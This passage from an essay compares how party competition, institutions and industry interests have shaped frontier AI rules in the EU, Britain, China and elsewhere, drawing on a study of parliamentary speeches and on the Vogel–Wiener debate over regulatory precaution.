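Cato could reply that Trump's practices may end when he leaves office in January 2029, whereas a bad law could last for decades, because the filibuster and the veto make laws hard to repeal as well as pass. This is a good reason to be careful with shutdown powers, which a future president could abuse, but a weaker reason to block an incident-reporting rule or a yearly audit. If an audit law turned out to be useless, Larkfield would lose about $5 million a year, or 0.25% of its revenue, until Congress repealed it.

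## Party politics and AI rules outside the United States

The presidential veto, the filibuster and the super PAC are American institutions, so American experience alone can't show how party competition affects AI rules in general. Other democracies use the same companies' models but have different parties and procedures, and China regulates AI without competitive elections.

### What parties in 33 parliaments say about AI and work

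For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for words about AI and automation in each country's languages and found 19,411 speeches. A language model then picked out the 5,317 that connected AI with work. It labelled each by whether the speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity, and by what the speaker wanted done.

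The researchers did not give the model the speakers' party families. To check the model's output, one of them coded 538 speeches by hand, and the results matched almost 98% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work. A second person checked 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, and agreement fell to 86%.

Parliaments still spend little time on the subject. Speeches in the broad AI category rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of these that dealt with work rose from 18% to 34%. Speeches on AI and work therefore rose from about 0.2% to about 0.6% of all speeches.

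When speakers proposed a response, 55.2% of the mentions favoured enablement and investment, such as support for firms that adopt AI. Regulation or restriction made up 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation for workers 2.3%. The parties differed mainly in how they described the problem:

| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about 90% of speeches that took a view | Regulation |
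| Greens | More often a threat | Regulation and enablement about equally |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement |
| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives and radical right | Opportunity in 80–86% of speeches that took a view | Enablement |

Governing parties were also somewhat more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and favour its adoption, and less likely to describe it as a threat and favour regulation. This gap remained after accounting for party family, country and year, but it was smaller than the differences between party families.

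These results fit the politicians' dilemma badly. In many countries, the main rivals for power are a social democratic party and a conservative or Christian democratic one, and both lean towards promoting AI. They might therefore compete to promise more investment in it. The radical left supports restriction most clearly but seldom leads governments.

### From work to frontier models

A party can want hospitals to adopt AI quickly and also want developers to test powerful models before release, so a study of speeches about AI and work provides little direct evidence about frontier rules. Even the speeches that favoured regulation were mostly about other issues, with 36% of their content on copyright and the protection of creative work and media, and another 27% on safeguards against job losses. A speech about bioweapons or loss of control would be among the roughly 14,000 that the researchers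 set aside unless the speaker connected it with work.

The data also end before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. They treat each party as a whole, which hides divisions such as the one between Republicans who want to restrain AI companies and those who want to help them. And as Chueri and Törnberg point out, speeches don't show what governments enact.

The gap between governing and opposition parties is the finding most likely to apply to frontier rules. Ministers answer for economic growth and public services, and they deal with AI companies as investors and suppliers. An opposition party can call for strict rules without risking any of these things. In the politicians' dilemma, winning office would raise *c*, the extra loss to a party that backs a strict law.

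However, the study does not show that taking office changes a party's position, because it compares parties in office with parties outside it, and the two groups may have differed before either took office. Following one party from opposition into government would be a better test, and Britain's Labour Party provides an example.

### Why European rules overtook American ones

American health, safety and environmental rules were generally stricter than European ones between 1960 and 1990, and then European rules generally became stricter. David Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) attributes the change to public pressure, officials' preferences and the standard of proof that regulators apply to a risk.

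From about 1990, Europeans worried more about many risks, while Americans became more satisfied with the rules they had. The reviewer in LSE's *Book Review* (2012) finds this explanation convincing for food policy, because the mad cow crisis of the 1990s made Europeans distrust their regulators, but less satisfying for some other policies.

Public pressure on AI does not clearly differ between Europe and the United States. Most Americans want more AI regulation than they have. In the parliamentary study, speakers in Spain, Belgium and Italy tended to describe AI as a threat to work, while those in Germany and the United States strongly tended to describe it as an opportunity.

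Vogel's account of officials' preferences fits AI better. Until 1990 both American parties often supported stricter rules, and some of the largest expansions of environmental regulation came under Republican presidents. Federal policymaking then split along party lines, while influential centre-right politicians in Europe continued to support strict rules. On this account, the rivalry between Nixon and Muskie could produce a strict law because neither party yet stood for deregulation. Today's Republican president opposes binding AI rules, which makes a similar rivalry harder to start.

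European officials also tied strict standards to the single market, in which a product that is legal in one member state can be sold in all of them. Companies got one set of rules for the whole market in exchange for stronger protection of the public. The US Congress has been unable to agree on a similar exchange for AI.

The standard of proof matters because a regulator can make two kinds of mistake. Suppose blocking a harmless product costs society *B*, and allowing a harmful one costs *H*. If *p* is the probability of harm, blocking the product does more good than damage when:

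*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

An agency that considers blocking a safe product as bad as allowing a harmful one blocks a product only when harm is more likely than not. An agency that considers allowing a harmful product four times as bad blocks it when the chance of harm is above 20%. If the chance is 30%, the first agency allows the product and the second blocks it. According to Vogel, American procedures came to emphasise avoiding needless rules, while the European Union adopted the precautionary principle, which lets officials act while a risk is still uncertain.

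AI laws show a similar difference in who must provide evidence about risk. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer can try to persuade the European Commission, the EU's executive body, otherwise. The emergency power proposed in California would require officials to have compelling evidence of danger before acting.

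In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) deny that the shift Vogel describes took place. They cite their own comparison of 100 representative risks between 1970 and 2004. Europe and the United States were equally cautious throughout on about a third of the risks, and only 5% showed the reversal Vogel describes. Even on mad cow disease, the United States became more cautious than Europe. Wiener and colleagues argue that Vogel relied on prominent cases, which can mislead.

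They also object to Vogel's third factor. American presidents had required officials to assess the costs and benefits of new rules at least ten years before 1990, and the EU adopted similar assessments from 2001. If such reviews made rules milder, American rules should have become milder before 1990 and European rules after 2001, which is nearly the opposite of the shift Vogel describes. The European Commission published such an assessment with its AI proposal, which suggests that cost-benefit analysis doesn't rule out a strict law. Vogel's factors may still help to explain the EU's AI Act, but one law is poor evidence that Europeans are generally more cautious.

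### The European Union's new duties and delays

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT was released, so public alarm about chatbots did not prompt it. The proposal dealt mainly with uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, members of the European Parliament pressed for requirements for the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

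In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties on these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had a centrist president, a social democrat led Germany's government, and a radical-right party led Italy's, so party ideology doesn't explain their alliance. The interests of national industry explain it better, at least for France and Germany, whose start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha had lobbied against the duties.

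France, Germany and Italy needed only a fourth government to block the law. Most EU laws need the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, and these three countries have about 47% of the population between them. The compromise in December 2023 put lighter duties on most general-purpose models and heavier ones on those with systemic risk. Parliament approved the final law by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, with support from the centre-left and the centre-right.

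The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

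For Larkfield, the invented developer with $2 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be $60 million. With an 80% chance of discovery, the expected fine would be $48 million, about twice the $23 million Larkfield would gain by skipping its safety test. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far smaller. EU law is therefore stricter than the American state laws on penalties and on the power to stop a model, though it doesn't require a licence before release.

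The EU postponed a different set of duties, those on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Mario Draghi, former head of the European Central Bank and author of an influential report on European competitiveness, also called for a delay to the high-risk rules. The Trump administration was attacking European technology rules at the same time.

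The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, citing delays to the technical standards that companies needed to comply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin. Those duties will now start in December 2027 and August 2028. The amendments also tightened the law by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, starting in December 2026.

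The frontier duties may have survived because their costs fall mostly on a few American companies, whereas the high-risk duties affect banks, manufacturers and employers throughout Europe, which employ European voters. But the missing standards were also a real problem, and whether the delay was regulatory capture depends partly on whether that problem justified waiting so long.

### Britain's promised law

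British governments before 2024 preferred to regulate the uses of AI through existing agencies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how ChatGPT prompted the government to set up an institute to study AI risks and to host an international safety summit in 2023, but not to regulate frontier development. In the 2024 election campaign, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. It won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, but by September 2026 the government had not listed such a bill.

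A British government with a large Commons majority can pass almost any bill its own members support, because the House of Lords can usually only delay it and there is no presidential veto, so a stalemate between institutions can't explain Labour's delay on AI rules. Labour promised strict rules in opposition and hesitated in office, as expected from the parliamentary study. But this is only one party, so the change could also be due to its new prime minister, the economy or American pressure.

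Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes the lawyer John Buyers, who said the minister was overstating the position. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the work's owners, which is different from a ban. Copyright law also doesn't require testing of models that companies train abroad and offer in Britain.

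On 12 October Narayan announced amendments to a cyber security bill before Parliament. They would cover loss-of-control risks and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Including near misses would go further than California's definition of an incident, which usually requires actual harm. But the government had not settled many of the details.

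In November, a Commons committee asked for much more: an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, and a regulator that could pause high-risk training, prohibit a model's deployment and require independent checks of companies' safety claims (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). Such a law would be stricter than any US state's AI law.

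The subject soon became more urgent when officials at the AI Security Institute, as the 2023 institute is now called, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and an AI-enabled cyberattack disrupted the department that pays welfare benefits. On 30 November Burnham read MPs part of the letter, in which the officials said companies were using AI to build their next models and this seemed to be speeding up development (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times' judgement that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July.

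The attack worked like a focusing event, and Burnham could cite technical evidence from the letter, but he responded with diplomacy. He wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027 that covers human oversight, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he thinks common international principles should come before more national legislation, and that the government has no timetable for an AI bill.

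Britain has a practical reason to prefer an international agreement. Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets. Britain's institute also depends on voluntary cooperation, and the Trump administration for a time blocked foreign testers' access to frontier models. A strict British law might put that access at risk, while an agreement would bind other countries too.

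But agreement could take a long time, since Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The same report puts the annual budget of the American counterpart to Britain's institute at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of the British figure. Britain has therefore paid for much of the expertise a regulator would need, but it has not given anyone the legal power to use that expertise on a company that refuses to cooperate.

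The public pressure on Burnham came mainly from parliamentary committees, safety officials and former employees of AI companies. There is little sign that another large party is trying to win votes by promising stricter rules for frontier AI. Parties could still start competing to promise stricter rules, but two years of government promises did not depend on such competition.

### China's rules without rival parties

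China's Communist Party faces no electoral competition, yet China had binding rules for generative AI before any American state passed a frontier law. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register the service's algorithm. In practice, the system resembles licensing, because officials decide whether a chatbot can launch.

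Later rules have covered more products. In July 2026, requirements took effect for AI services that imitate human interaction. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents because of them.

Party competition is therefore not necessary for strict AI rules. But the Chinese rules focus more on public order and political control than on catastrophic accidents. For example, they require AI output to uphold "core socialist values". The 2023 measures also exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, so an attack by a model still in testing, like the one on Hugging Face, could start with a system they don't cover.

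Officials also weakened the 2023 measures before they took effect. An April draft would have made companies responsible for the accuracy of their training data, but the final version called for effective steps to improve its quality. A government without electoral rivals still has to choose between controlling an industry and helping it grow, though outsiders find it much harder to see who argued for what.

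Weak party competition can also accompany enthusiasm for AI. One party has governed Singapore since independence. In Chueri and Törnberg's data, Singapore's parliament is one of the two that talk most about AI and work. The government has also made AI adoption central to its economic strategy.

### Differences that limit the comparison

Besides party competition, these places differ in where the companies they regulate are based. Most leading frontier developers are American or Chinese, so members of the European Parliament mostly regulate foreign companies, while American legislators regulate companies that are also employers, taxpayers and campaign donors. European politicians might be as reluctant to regulate them as Newsom was if most of the leading AI companies were based in Brussels.

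British law also limits what parties and outside campaigners can spend on elections, so no network could spend there as Leading the Future did in the United States. If campaign money were the main cause of weak frontier rules, Britain should have found it easier to pass a frontier AI law. Companies can still influence the British government through investment, expertise and access to their models.

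Electoral systems affect whether disagreements over AI appear between parties or within them. Under proportional representation, voters who want to restrict AI can support a green or radical-left party, which may later bargain for a place in a coalition. In the United States, similar voters have to compete within the Democratic Party. A conflict between European parties may therefore resemble one between factions within an American party, and comparing only national parties would miss this similarity.

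Jurisdictions also influence one another's rules. Vogel observes that American states have copied European rules and that global companies often apply European standards to everything they sell. Developers that already run tests for the EU could therefore comply with a matching American rule more cheaply, but those tests could also make the American rule seem less urgent. Vogel suggests that state laws and companies' voluntary changes may have reduced public pressure for stricter federal rules on earlier risks.
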